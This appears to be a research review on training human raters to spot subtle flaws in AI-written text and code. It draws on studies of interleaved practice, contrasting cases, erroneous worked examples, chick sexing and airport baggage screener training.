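A lack of looking time therefore can't be the main reason blocking did worse. It may have contributed, because students whose attention fell more steeply during blocks tended to score lower, but with 25 people that pattern could easily be chance. Eye-tracking also doesn't measure what people are thinking about while they look.

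In a third experiment, Ge and colleagues varied how easily students could compare artists. They showed some paintings two at a time, some one after another, and some with an unrelated trivia question before each painting. The 25 students who completed the experiment later identified 54%, 32% and 19% of new paintings by these artists, respectively. Discriminative contrast predicts this result, but the researchers acknowledge that the trivia questions may have distracted students and that seeing two paintings together for six seconds may have led them to think harder about both.

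### How neighbouring examples steer attention

Some experiments have found that blocking works better than interleaving, which suggests that contrast isn't all that matters. Carvalho and Goldstone explain why the better order varies with a theory called sequential attention. A learner compares each new example with the one before it, attending to what they share if they belong to the same category and to what differs if they don't. The learner remembers the features that repeatedly receive attention and later uses them to judge new examples. Blocking gives more practice at finding shared features and interleaving gives more practice at finding differences, so the better order is the one that makes the deciding feature stand out.

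In the table below, each letter is a feature. The first letter determines whether an example belongs to category A or category B. The others are irrelevant, but the learner doesn't know this.

| | Neighbours when interleaved | What differs | Neighbours when blocked | What is shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the examples look alike | A P Q R, then B P Q R | First feature only | A P Q R, then A P Q S | First three features |
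| All the examples look different | A C D E, then B F G H | All four features | A C D E, then A J K L | First feature only |

When all the examples look alike, an interleaved sequence, which puts an A next to a B, leaves only one feature that could explain the change of category. A blocked sequence, which puts two A's together, leaves three features that could explain why the category stayed the same. When all the examples look different, a blocked sequence is more informative because two A's have only one feature in common. An A and a B then differ in every feature, so comparing an A with a B reveals very little.

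The two programs for averaging school test scores are like the first row, because they differ only in the order of two lines. A sound program paired with a flawed one written for a different client would be more like the second row. Hammer and colleagues, whose research Carvalho and Goldstone discuss, argued that comparing examples from different categories is useful mainly when the examples are very similar, and that arbitrary pairs can interfere with learning. Adults who saw only a few pairs varied widely in how much they learned, even when the pairs were carefully chosen. A pair generator must therefore keep everything except the flaw as constant as it can, and raters will probably need many pairs.

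In an earlier experiment, Carvalho and Goldstone had found that changing only the kind of category could change whether a blocked or an interleaved order worked better. In *Effects of interleaved and blocked study on delayed test of category learning* (2014), they tested whether this effect would last. Students learned to sort drawings of "alien cells" into species. Each cell had eight features, one of which decided its species. Some students saw cells that were nearly identical apart from that feature, while others saw cells that shared only that feature with members of their own species. All of the students learned three species in a mostly blocked order and three in a mostly interleaved order, guessing each cell's species and then seeing the answer. They took a test straight afterwards and another about 24 hours later, following a brief refresher.

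Interleaving led to better test scores when the cells looked alike. When they looked different, neither order was clearly better, although the theory predicts that blocking would help. The delay did not change this overall pattern. Because the benefits of spacing often grow with time, this counts against distributed practice as the main explanation, but 24 hours may have been too short for that growth to appear. Brunmair and Richter cite a classroom study of mathematics in which interleaving had an advantage of 0.42 standard deviations after one day and 0.79 after 30 days.

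The experiment also lost 34 of its 178 students because they did not complete the second session and four because of computer errors, and the researchers excluded 27 who had learned too little. Of those 27, 24 had been learning the look-alike cells, so the advantage of interleaving for those cells was found only among students who could learn the task. Some raters might likewise make little progress on very subtle flaws, whatever order a course used.

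Practice scores were a misleading measure of learning. Students were more accurate while studying in blocks, probably because the right answer was often the same as the previous one. A course that adjusted its lessons to raters' practice scores could choose blocks for the wrong reason.

### How the benefit varies with the material

Brunmair and Richter analysed 59 papers with 8,466 participants. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the average score after interleaving minus the average score after blocking, in standard deviations. A positive value means scores were higher after interleaving. If a range includes zero, the studies don't establish which order is better on average.

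| Material | Results | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 70 | 0.67 | 0.57 to 0.77 |
| Photographs | 19 | 0.35 | 0.16 to 0.55 |
| Artificial pictures | 63 | 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.44 |
| Mathematical tasks | 45 | 0.34 | 0.11 to 0.57 |
| Explanatory texts | 25 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 |
| Words | 13 | −0.39 | −0.64 to −0.14 |
| Tastes | 3 | 0.57 | −0.11 to 1.26 |
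| All materials | 238 | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |

The benefit was about the same for new examples as for ones people had studied, so interleaving did more than help people memorise the training set. The benefit may be smaller than the overall average, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. A statistical correction for missing studies lowered the average from 0.42 to 0.29. But when Brunmair and Richter looked at each type of material separately, they found signs of missing studies only for artificial pictures.

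AI outputs are mostly text and code, and the evidence is weakest for the materials that most resemble them. The average for explanatory texts combines results from very different tasks. In one study, interleaving helped people learn to distinguish psychological disorders from written case descriptions. In another, mixing a text on the immune system with one on female reproduction made no difference. Disorders can have overlapping symptoms, but few people would confuse immunity with reproduction, so learners had little to gain from contrasting them. In a third study, interleaving helped people learn which of three statistical tests suited a described piece of research. Raters make a fairly similar judgement when they assess an AI-written analysis.

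Blocking did better in the studies of words. In one study, people had to learn concepts such as "is loud" or "lives underground" from lists of words that had little else in common. The shared property is easier to find by seeing several things that live underground than by comparing a rose with a cave, which differ in dozens of ways. English speakers also learned French pronunciation rules better when they studied words grouped by rule. There were only 13 such results, and Brunmair and Richter warn that something other than the use of words may explain them.

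Brunmair and Richter also tested the role of similarity directly. Five people rated how closely the examples in 71 sets of materials resembled members of their own category and of other categories. Interleaving helped more when the categories resembled each other, as sequential attention theory predicts. But it also helped more when members of the same category differed from each other, which conflicts with a simple rule that varied categories should be blocked. Brunmair and Richter present this second result as support for the theory, although they had earlier written that the theory predicted the opposite.

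The two can perhaps be reconciled. The statistical model estimated the effect of similarity within categories while holding similarity between categories constant. If an example resembles a rival category more than its own, looking for shared features may mislead the learner, and contrast may be the best way to find the feature that matters. The second row of the earlier table describes a different situation, in which similarity is low both within and between categories.

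Both similarity effects depend on Brunmair and Richter's decision to remove 12 extreme results before running their main models. When they put those results back, the effects shrank to less than a tenth of a standard deviation and were no longer statistically significant. The effects did hold up across several smaller sets of studies, but similarity is still a less reliable guide to ordering a curriculum than the table of letters suggests.

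### Who benefits, and whether they know it

Most of these studies tested university students, and Brunmair and Richter found larger benefits for students than for other people. In the samples that reported age, younger groups also benefited more. Raters may be older and have more varied backgrounds, so they may gain less from a course.

The relation with age is complex. In *Learning Natural Categories*, Dong, He and colleagues (2025) taught children of about nine and young adults to identify six kinds of rock, including basalt, obsidian and gabbro. Each person studied six photographs of each kind, with three kinds shown in blocks and three interleaved, and then identified rocks in new photographs. In the first experiment, 26 children and 26 young adults guessed the kind of each rock and then saw the correct answer. In the second, 37 children and 39 young adults studied labelled photographs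 for as long as they liked.

Interleaving helped both age groups in both experiments, but it helped the adults more. In the second experiment, it raised the adults' accuracy by 19 percentage points and the children's by nine. Dong and colleagues suggest that adults are better at directing attention to the features that matter, though they did not measure attention. The results need not conflict with the pooled analysis, which compared studies of different materials.

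Before each test, participants predicted how well they would do. In the first experiment, both children and adults overestimated their accuracy after studying in blocks. After interleaving, the children's predictions were about right and the adults' were too low. In the second experiment, the adults' predictions were roughly accurate after blocking and again too low after interleaving.

Raters who have learned to spot flaws but doubt their ability might defer to an AI's verdict when they should trust their own. A course could show raters their scores on new outputs, so that they don't have to judge their progress by how hard the lessons felt. None of these experiments tested whether seeing their scores would make people less likely to defer.

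### Applying the results to sound and flawed outputs

No known experiment has compared these schedules for training raters to find subtle flaws in AI outputs, so what follows is inference. Sound outputs vary widely because they answer different requests in different ways, and flawed outputs also vary because they contain many kinds of flaw. Yet a subtly flawed output may look more like a sound answer to the same request than like any other flawed output. In Brunmair and Richter's main analysis, categories that varied internally but closely resembled each other favoured interleaving. Both the theory and the evidence therefore favour comparing sound outputs with flawed ones, as contrasting pairs do.

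Contrast alone may not teach raters to recognise the same kind of flaw in a new setting. The flawed school program averages the data before filtering it. The same mistake could appear in a program that should report the average of each shop's purchases above £10, but instead averages all purchases and then drops the shops whose average is too low, or in a written report on hospital stays that should leave out patients who stayed less than a day, but instead leaves out whole wards with short average stays. Like the words for things that live underground, these examples share an idea but little else. Seeing several in a row should make the idea easier to recognise.

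A curriculum can do both. For example, raters could study four pairs in a row about averaging too early, each from a different subject and each with a sound version beside the flawed one. The pairs would alternate between sound and flawed while staying with one kind of flaw. After similar sets on other kinds of flaw, raters could practise on a mixture. Brunmair and Richter describe a study of fractions in which children did better when the type of task changed often than when the type of diagram did, so it matters which feature of the lessons alternates. Carvalho and Goldstone also suggest, as an idea for future research, starting with blocks and moving on to interleaving, because people may need to know what a category's members share before they can make good use of the differences.

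Explanations could change which order works best. Carvalho and Goldstone describe an experiment in which people learned concepts from examples. Those who also received a definition of each concept did better with blocking, while those who saw only examples did better with interleaving. A course for raters would probably explain each flaw, because raters left to work it out themselves would waste time and might learn the wrong rule. A trial of contrasting pairs should therefore compare different orders with the explanations included, instead of assuming that results from paintings shown without explanations will apply.

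Training by contrast might also prepare raters too narrowly. Carvalho and Goldstone give the example of a student who learns to tell rhombuses from other four-sided shapes by checking whether all four sides are equal. That check won't help the student recognise parallelograms later, but a student who had studied rhombuses in a block might have noticed that their opposite sides are parallel. Carvalho and Goldstone predict that blocking may be safer when nobody knows which distinctions people will need later, though they had no direct evidence for this. Raters face the same uncertainty whenever a new version of the model they oversee makes new kinds of mistakes. Those who have learned only what separates today's flawed programs from sound ones may be less prepared than those who have also studied what sound programs have in common.

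## Classroom experiments with contrasting cases and faulty solutions

A painter's style shows in a single painting. Raters can't find many flaws in AI text and code that way, because each line looks acceptable and the error lies in how one line leads to the next. This false proof that 5 is greater than 16 has such an error:

```
log(1/4) > log(1/5)
2 > 1
2 × log(1/4) > 1 × log(1/5)
log(1/16) > log(1/5)
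1/16 > 1/5
5 > 16
```

The first two lines are true. The third multiplies them together, which works for positive numbers but can fail for negative ones, and the logarithms of 1/4 and 1/5 are both negative. The remaining lines follow correctly from the third.

In *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 pupils at a highly regarded Shanghai high school a proof of this kind and two other faulty solutions. The eight pupils who were strong at mathematics all found all three errors. Of the eight average pupils, two found the error in the false proof and five found the error in each of the other solutions. The tasks used only ordinary school mathematics, so the average pupils may well have known the rules without thinking to check whether each step obeyed them.

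Luo and colleagues also review research on how people check proofs. In one study, 13 undergraduates read a faulty proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. Six judged it incorrect, and only two could give a reasonable explanation of the error. In an eye-tracking study, 12 mathematicians tended to look back and forth between consecutive lines, working out the unstated reason that linked them, while 18 undergraduates spent more time on surface features. Raters need the same habit of working out how one step leads to the next, and a course of contrasting pairs would have to teach it.

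### Near misses

A pair of solutions can draw attention to a faulty step if they differ only in that step. The computer scientist Patrick Winston used similar examples around 1970 in a program that learned concepts from descriptions of toy blocks. He called them near misses because each failed to fit a concept in just one respect.

Winston's program learned, for instance, that an arch is two upright blocks with a third resting on top. In one near miss, the two uprights touched. Nothing else had changed, so the program could infer that an arch needs a gap between its uprights. In another, the third block lay on the ground, which taught the program that the uprights must support it. The only fault in each near miss was how the blocks were arranged. If the uprights had touched and the third block had also been on the ground, the program could not have determined which fault mattered.

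The two school programs with swapped lines are near misses in the same sense. But Winston's program had an advantage over a human novice because its descriptions already listed relations such as touching and supporting. A novice comparing two versions of an argument may notice that the words differ without noticing which relation has changed.

### Analysing cases before hearing the explanation

Schwartz and Bransford (1998), in *A Time for Telling*, argued that novices often get little from an explanation until they have noticed the distinctions it explains. They tested this by teaching students about memory. Their contrasting cases were simplified results from classic experiments, which were much messier than near misses. In one experiment, people who read about a patient's visit to the doctor forgot most of the unusual events but remembered that the patient had forgotten his wallet. Students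 had to find and graph such patterns without knowing what the experiments were for. They then got the explanation from a lecture or a textbook chapter. For the wallet result, it was that people remember obstacles to a goal.

About a week later, students read a description of a new experiment. In it, people would read a vague passage about washing clothes, some with a title and some without, and then write down what they remembered. The students predicted the results and scored a point for each course concept they applied correctly.

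In the most tightly controlled of three experiments, 36 students with no background in psychology split into three groups that spent equal time on the material.

| First 80 minutes | 30 minutes, two days later | Share of possible predictions made |
|---|---|---|
| Analysed the cases | Heard a lecture | 43.8% |
| Summarised a chapter | Heard a lecture | 14.6% |
| Analysed the cases | Analysed the cases again | 16.7% |

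Students needed both the cases and the explanation. Neither two rounds of explanation nor two rounds of looking for patterns helped them much.

An earlier experiment showed how easily teachers could overlook this. Its 21 students analysed the cases for half of the concepts and read a summary of the cases for the other half, then heard a lecture on all the concepts. They averaged 93% on a true-or-false quiz and did well on both halves. But when they had to make predictions, they mostly used the concepts whose cases they had analysed. Raters might likewise agree in a quiz that a step in an argument needs a reason, then fail to notice a missing reason in a fluent report. A quiz about kinds of flaw is therefore a poor way to test a course for raters.

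Students did not have to spot every pattern to benefit. In an experiment with 18 graduate students, those who had missed a pattern in the cases still used the relevant concept in their predictions 44% of the time after reading the chapter. Students who had summarised the chapter instead used the concepts they had included in their summaries 26% of the time. Schwartz and Bransford suggest that noticing some distinctions prepares people to understand others when they read about them. If so, raters could learn from a set of pairs even if they can't work out some of them.

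The groups were very small, one of the two people who scored the predictions knew which group each student belonged to, and no group received the explanation before the cases. Schwartz later tested explaining first with 128 adolescents studying physics. Some learned the formulas and then practised on contrasting cases, while others had to invent formulas from the same cases and heard the explanation afterwards. Both groups became equally good at using the formulas, but Schwartz concluded that explaining first can stop students from learning the deeper structure they need for transfer.

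### Pooled results on comparing cases

*Learning Through Case Comparisons* (Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn, 2013) combined 336 results from 57 experiments. People who compared cases scored on average 0.50 standard deviations higher than people who learned in other ways (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.56). They scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than people who studied the same cases one after another, which is the more relevant comparison for deciding whether to show raters two outputs together.

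The size of the benefit varied with how the experiments were run:

| Condition | Average advantage of comparing | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the comparison | 1.18 | 0.93 to 1.44 |
| Explanation before the comparison | 0.37 | 0.24 to 0.50 |
| No explanation | 0.47 | 0.41 to 0.54 |
| Learners looked for similarities | 0.68 | 0.60 to 0.75 |
| Learners looked for both | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.36 |
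| Learners looked for differences | −0.19 | −0.30 to −0.07 |
| Test immediately afterwards | 0.57 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Test later the same day | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.64 |
| Test on a later day | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.34 |

Only seven experiments gave an explanation after the comparison. Three of them were Schwartz and Bransford's own, and those three had the largest effects, so the figure for explaining afterwards is weaker independent support for their work than it looks. The experiments also differed in many other ways, including their subjects and their tests, so we can't conclude from the table that moving an explanation from before the comparison to after it would triple its value.

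The negative figure for looking for differences comes from a single experiment, in which pupils compared two ways of solving an equation and considered when one would be easier. It may not apply to contrasting pairs, which ask learners what separates a sound output from a flawed one. In many of the other experiments, both cases illustrated the same principle, so learners had to find what the cases shared rather than the kind of difference that a contrasting pair is meant to teach. Alfieri and colleagues also classed Schwartz and Bransford's experiments as searches for similarities, although Schwartz and Bransford credited their results to the distinctions that students noticed. The advantage of looking for similarities may be more relevant when raters study several examples of the same kind of flaw.

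The smaller benefit on later days matters more, because raters have to use their training for weeks or months. Schwartz and Bransford found large effects after about a week, so the benefit doesn't have to shrink, but testing raters only at the end of a lesson would probably overstate what they will remember.

### A pair with and without its explanation

Suppose an AI system writes a report for a delivery firm on the two garages that service its vans. Here is a flawed version:

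> The firm has 1,000 vans. Garage A services 800 of them and Garage B services 200. Last year 100 vans broke down, 60 from Garage A and 40 from Garage B. Garage A's vans therefore made up 60% of the breakdowns and Garage B's made up 40%. A van from Garage B was less likely to break down.

And here is its sound twin:

> The firm has 1,000 vans. Garage A services 800 of them and Garage B services 200. Last year 100 vans broke down, 60 from Garage A and 40 from Garage B. That is 7.5% of Garage A's vans and 20% of Garage B's, so a van from Garage A was less likely to break down.

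Learners who see only these two texts and the labels "flawed" and "sound" can tell that the error is somewhere in the last two sentences. But they could still learn the wrong rule, such as distrusting percentages that add up to 100 or favouring whichever garage has more vans, because both rules fit this pair.

The next step is to add an explanation of the error. Every number in the flawed version is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. To find how likely a van from each garage was to break down, the report should divide each garage's breakdowns by the number of vans that garage services. The flawed version divides by the total number of breakdowns instead, which ignores the base rate, here each garage's share of all the vans. Garage A services 80% of the vans, so it would account for about 80 of the 100 breakdowns if vans from both garages were equally reliable, but it accounts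 for only 60.

This explanation gives learners a question they can ask about other claims. Suppose another report says that 70% of complaints come from customers who use a firm's app, and concludes that app users complain more than other customers. Learners can ask what share of all customers use the app. If it is 90%, app users complain less than other customers. The explanation also shows when 60% would be the right figure, such as when the firm wants to know which garage's vans will need more tow trucks.

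The sound version contains only a modest claim. It leaves out the conclusion that Garage A does better work, because the firm might send its newest vans there. Including that conclusion would make the pair invalid.

Schwartz and Bransford's results suggest having learners try to explain why only one of the conclusions follows before giving them the explanation. No known experiment has tested this order with raters and flawed arguments of this kind.

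### Learning from incorrect solutions

Mathematics teachers have used something close to contrasting pairs by showing pupils an incorrect solution next to a correct one. In *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples*, Durkin (2009) randomly assigned 74 fourth- and fifth-grade pupils to compare either an incorrect solution with a correct one or two correct solutions. The lessons covered the size of decimals, where a pupil may think that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7. Pupils who saw incorrect solutions learned correct procedures better and remembered more of the key concepts. Both groups compared examples, so the benefit must have come from including errors and not from comparison alone.

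It is less clear why errors help. Durkin (2012) pointed out in *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude* that pupils might benefit from comparing right with wrong, or simply from seeing a common misconception. If seeing the misconception is enough, raters could study flawed outputs alone, and nobody would have to produce matching correct versions. *The influence of the order and congruency* describes another theory, in which an error brings the learner to an impasse and the effort of getting past it improves understanding.

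Some learners get stuck when they study faulty solutions. In experiments with probability problems, Große and Renkl (2007) found that mixing correct and incorrect solutions helped students who already knew a fair amount to solve unfamiliar problems. Students who knew little did better with correct solutions alone. Marking the errors helped these weaker students but made no clear difference to the stronger ones, who could presumably find the errors on their own.

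This seems to conflict with Schwartz and Bransford's advice to let students look for themselves, but a course can show where an error is without explaining why it is one. Highlighting the last two sentences of the van reports would spare novices the search and still leave them to work out what went wrong. Roelle and Berthold, in *Effects of Comparing Contrasting Cases and Inventing on Learning*, similarly warn that when cases are complex, learners may need more guidance than a prompt to compare them. The course would have to phase out the highlighting as raters improved, because the outputs they judge at work won't have any.

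The experiment closest to the van example found no benefit from contrast. In *Enhancing students' critical thinking skills* (2021), Van Peppen, Verkoeijen and colleagues taught Dutch students to avoid common biases in reasoning. After the same initial instruction, one group compared correct and incorrect solutions side by side. The other three studied only correct solutions, studied only incorrect ones, or solved practice problems. The 170 students in the main analysis improved at the kinds of task they had studied, and had improved further when tested three weeks later. But the four groups did not differ in how much they learned or how well they handled new kinds of task.

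The experiment was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a medium-sized advantage, but it had only a 42% chance of detecting a small one. All the students also received the explanation before the examples, the order that did less well in the pooled results. This order may be why contrast made no difference, but testing that would require an experiment that varies it.

Asking students to explain more doesn't reliably help either. In an earlier experiment, van Peppen, Verkoeijen and colleagues prompted students to explain their reasoning to themselves as they practised (*Effects of Self-explaining on Learning and Transfer of Critical Thinking Skills*, 2018). The prompts lowered students' later scores on two of the task types they had practised and did not improve transfer. According to the 2021 paper, training in unbiased reasoning has repeatedly failed to transfer to new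 types of problem. Raters who learn to notice a missing base rate may therefore get no better at noticing other flaws, for example a conclusion that confuses correlation with cause. A curriculum would then need separate lessons for each important kind of flaw.

### Solving problems and finding faults

Most of these experiments tested whether students could solve problems themselves, whereas raters start with someone else's finished answer. A student who correctly calculates the two vans' risks when asked might not calculate them at all when reading a fluent report that already gives a conclusion.

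In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system* (Adams, McLaren and colleagues, 2014), some of the 208 middle-school pupils found, explained and corrected a fictional pupil's errors with decimals, while others solved the same problems and received feedback. Those who had worked on errors did better on a delayed test and were also better at "judging answer correctness". The Learning Scientists' *Learning Math from Errors* explains that the pupils were judging how well they themselves were doing on the test. That skill could help a rater decide when to ask for a second opinion, but it isn't the same as finding faults in another person's work.

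The better score on the delayed test is easier to interpret. *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples* (McLaren, Adams and Mayer, 2015) also reported a delayed benefit in a replication with 390 pupils. In the earlier study, pupils liked the lessons with errors less than ordinary problem-solving, which is another sign that learners' impressions are a poor guide to what helps them.

Even experiments that measure fault-finding may not treat it as the main outcome. Beege, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, gave 128 students example programs, some with errors in the structure of the code and some with errors in its logic. They recorded how accurately students found and corrected the errors as a possible explanation for how much the students learned. In a study of raters, the main outcome would be how accurately they found and corrected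 errors in new programs. Luo and colleagues measured fault-finding directly, but they trained nobody, and all three of their main tasks contained an error, so they could not measure false alarms.

An experiment described in Stockholm University's advice to teachers tested something closer to judging other people's work. Students showed more critical thinking when they compared research studies than when they critiqued them one at a time. They did just as well at comparing when they skipped the separate critiques, so the earlier practice wasn't the cause. But they had both studies in front of them, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would find more faults in a single new study.

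## Evidence from trained inspectors and professional raters

Hatchery workers sort day-old chicks by sex, and airport screeners look for weapons in X-ray images of bags. Both judge each item with no correct example beside it for comparison. Like raters of AI output, they search for faint or rare signs, and researchers have measured how training affects their performance. But they look for shapes, whereas a rater usually has to follow a line of reasoning.

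### One contrast in the hatchery

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females before spending money on feed. At a day old, the visible difference is in a pinhead-sized bump inside the vent. Professional sexers look at it for about half a second and sort close to 1,000 chicks an hour. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, interviewed five of them. On average, the sexers estimated that they took 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and a little over three years to reach their best, which was above 99%.

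Biederman had looked at a published set of 18 pictures on and off for almost 20 years without seeing how the male and female chicks differed. The researchers took the pictures to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and he circled the place to look. Inside the circles, the male bumps bulged and the female ones were flat or concave.

The researchers then gave the pictures to 36 students and staff at two universities who knew nothing about chicks. Half of them sorted the pictures, spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and what shape to look for, and sorted the pictures again in a new order. Their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. The other half sorted the pictures twice without the sheet and did slightly worse the second time, at 54%, so a second look alone doesn't explain the gain.

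The five professionals scored only 72% on these pictures, which an earlier researcher had chosen to show rare and difficult types. The test doesn't show that a minute of reading is as good as three years of practice. The rule came from the test pictures themselves, so nobody knows how the novices would have done on new ones. The professionals were also used to live birds, where they can press on the bump and watch its shape change. Still, after reading the rule, the novices missed mostly the same pictures as the professionals, which suggests that both groups relied on the same feature.

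Instruction worked quickly because one contrast is enough to classify most cases, and the novices hadn't known where to look for it. The professionals had spent most of their learning time on rare types in which the bulge is hard to see. Biederman and Shiffrar suggested an album of these types so that learners could compare similar ones directly. The album would have resembled a set of contrasting pairs, but they didn't test it.

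Raters may also need only a sentence of instruction, such as "check whether the filter comes before the average", to spot some flaws in AI outputs. A trial of contrasting pairs should therefore include a group that reads a page of advice and sees no pairs, to test whether the pairs help more than advice alone.

### Learning to name species

The sheet of instructions gave novices a rule, but people can also become better at seeing differences that nobody has put into words. Tanaka, Curran and Sheinberg (2005), in *The Training and Transfer of Real-World Perceptual Expertise*, trained people on pictures of owls and wading birds. Everyone saw both families equally often, but they had to learn the name of each species in one family and only say which family a bird belonged to for the other.

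Before and after the training, participants judged whether two pictures showed the same species. They improved much more on the family whose species they had learned to name. The improvement carried over to new pictures of the species they had studied and to other species in that family.

Looking at many birds was therefore not enough. Raters who label hundreds of AI outputs "good" or "bad" may likewise learn less than raters who have to name the kind of flaw. The transfer to new species is also encouraging, but a new species of owl shares obvious features with familiar owls, such as the position of its beak, wings and eyes. A new kind of flaw in an AI output may have nothing so obvious in common with the old ones.

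### Computer training for airport screeners

Airport screening is the closest working precedent for the proposal, because screeners train on examples that software assembles and then judge real bags. Many objects look unfamiliar on an X-ray, and few screeners have ever seen a bomb. European rules require at least six hours of image training and testing every six months.

One program, X-Ray Tutor, adapts its curriculum to each screener. It shows a bag for up to 15 seconds, and the screener clicks on any threat and decides whether the bag may pass. The screener then learns whether the decision was right, and any threat flickers on the screen. Early lessons show each threat from an easy angle in a fairly empty bag. As the screener improves, the program turns the threat to harder angles, covers it with other objects and puts it in fuller bags.

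Two European airports compared X-Ray Tutor with conventional training software over six months. Screeners trained for about 20 minutes a week and took a test at the start, after three months and after six. The test used 128 bags, each shown once with a threat and once without, so it measured false alarms as well as hits. Half of the threats were in X-Ray Tutor's library, and the other half were not but each resembled a threat that was. The table shows how much sensitivity (d′) improved in the first three months, in standard deviations of the screeners' scores. The actual scores are secret for security reasons.

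| Airport and software | Screeners | Threats in X-Ray Tutor | Similar threats outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First airport, X-Ray Tutor | 97 | 1.19 | 0.92 |
| First airport, conventional | 112 | none | none |
| Second airport, X-Ray Tutor | 84 | 1.77 | 1.24 |
| Second airport, conventional | 79 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The gains were largest for home-made bombs. Screeners had found these much harder to detect than guns, but after six months of training with X-Ray Tutor they detected both about equally well. Detection of knives improved least, perhaps because knives are small and have few distinctive features.

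These are large effects in working professionals, but adapting the lessons may not have caused them. X-Ray Tutor also had hundreds of threats in up to 72 views, which it could combine with more than 6,000 bags. The conventional programs had far fewer threats, in fixed combinations with bags. The researchers also had to rely on the security companies' reports of how long the comparison groups had trained. If variety mattered more than adaptation, an AI generator could still be useful, because it can produce many different examples cheaply.

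Training took a long time to reach its full effect. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) cites a four-year analysis of 5,717 screeners in which detection improved greatly over roughly the first 50 hours of training and slowly after that. At 20 minutes a week, 50 hours takes almost three years.

Chavaillaz and colleagues also compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students, some of whom had an automated aid that marked suspected guns and knives. The aid improved the students' detection but not the screeners', although the screeners agreed with it more often. Their higher agreement may reflect skill rather than deference. The aid never missed a weapon, so agreeing was correct whenever it reported that a bag was clear, and more skilled people would agree more often anyway. An aid that sometimes missed weapons would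 have better tested whether training keeps people independent.

### How far the skill reaches

The threats in the airport test were similar, so screeners may have learned what guns and bombs look like in general or only the shapes they had practised. McCarley, Kramer and colleagues addressed this in *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* by changing the targets. In each of five sessions, sixteen young adults searched 300 bags, 60 of which contained a knife. The knives came from one set of four in the first four sessions and from a different set, with less similar shapes, in the fifth.

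| | First session | Fourth session | Fifth session, new knives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knives found | 71% | 80% | 76% |
| Knives found when the person had looked at them | 77% | 89% | 85% |
| False alarms | 5% | 4% | 4% |

A little over half of the gain remained when the knives were changed. Some of that may have come from getting used to the task and the bags, since no group was tested on the new knives after practising only on bags without knives. Eye-tracking showed that practice made people more likely to recognise the knife when they looked at it, but no more likely to look at it. Practice can therefore reduce failures of recognition, which is also the difficulty raters have when they read every line of an AI's answer and still miss the flaw.

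Other experiments found a steeper loss. University at Buffalo's *Cognitive Studies Have Possible Implications for Aviation Security* (2005) describes research by the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues, who occasionally repeated the same target images as people searched cluttered displays. Detection improved while the images recurred and dropped sharply when new members of the same categories replaced them, both for abstract shapes and for knives, guns and scissors. British aviation security had already seen screeners' scores on test images rise steadily, then fall when the authorities changed the images.

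The airport trial does not necessarily contradict this, because its unfamiliar threats were similar in shape to familiar ones, and screeners may have recognised them by that similarity. Both results are consistent with a skill that transfers to similar items but weakens as the similarity decreases.

People can learn from repeated examples. Novices who practised choosing which of two chest X-rays showed a tumour also got better at judging new X-rays, and six rounds with 30 images helped about as much as three rounds with 60. But if a course for raters reused a fixed bank of flawed outputs, scores would rise as raters became familiar with the bank, and the course's managers could mistake this familiarity for skill. Testing on new outputs would help, but they must also look different from the old ones. For raters trained on a program that averages test scores before filtering them, a hospital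 report with the same mistake in its reasoning would be a harder and more informative test than another such program.

Trainers can also teach people what harmless things look like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports four experiments in which novices learned to recognise 14 kinds of permitted item instead of threats. They could then search bags effectively by noticing what didn't belong. The method suits bags because most of their contents fall into a few familiar kinds. Sound AI outputs vary much more, and a subtle flaw seldom looks out of place. But trainers don't have to predict the next threat, so the method would be worth testing on raters of a model whose flaws keep changing.

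### Planting threats in real bags

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, so they learn little about finding one from ordinary work. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* The system adds a stored X-ray image of a threat to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the system had added a threat. The system records hits and misses, and many European airports retrain screeners whose hit rate is too low. In one sample, screeners judged about a third of the images to look unrealistic in some way.

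A company could do the same with AI outputs by slipping some with known flaws into a rater's queue. It could then continuously measure what its raters miss, which it can't do from ordinary work.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) examined whether such scores reflect how well screeners detect real threats, using four years of records from one European airport, with about 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners. The analysis also included 1,184 covert tests, in which the airport had people try to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher hit rates on projected threats were more likely to pass these tests, with odds almost 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in hit rate.

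But the scores overstated how much screeners would catch. Screeners found 79% of the items in covert tests, while their average hit rate on projected threats was higher and rose over the years to about 90%. The rise could reflect better detection or greater familiarity with the images, since the airport was replacing as few as a tenth of them each year. The two can't be separated from the records. Screeners would also have scored better if they had just become more suspicious, and there is no usable false-alarm rate to check this against. Screeners stop many bags for other reasons, such as large bottles of liquid, so a stopped bag isn't necessarily a false alarm.

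High scores also made it harder to tell good screeners from weak ones. In the first half-year, about 93 projected threats per screener were enough for a rough comparison, in which 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the last half-year, the same comparison required 189. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. For decisions that affect a person's job, they recommend a stricter standard, which would have required 159 to 324 threats per screener. Companies that want to assess individual raters may need a similar number of planted flaws per rater, and someone would have to check each flaw.

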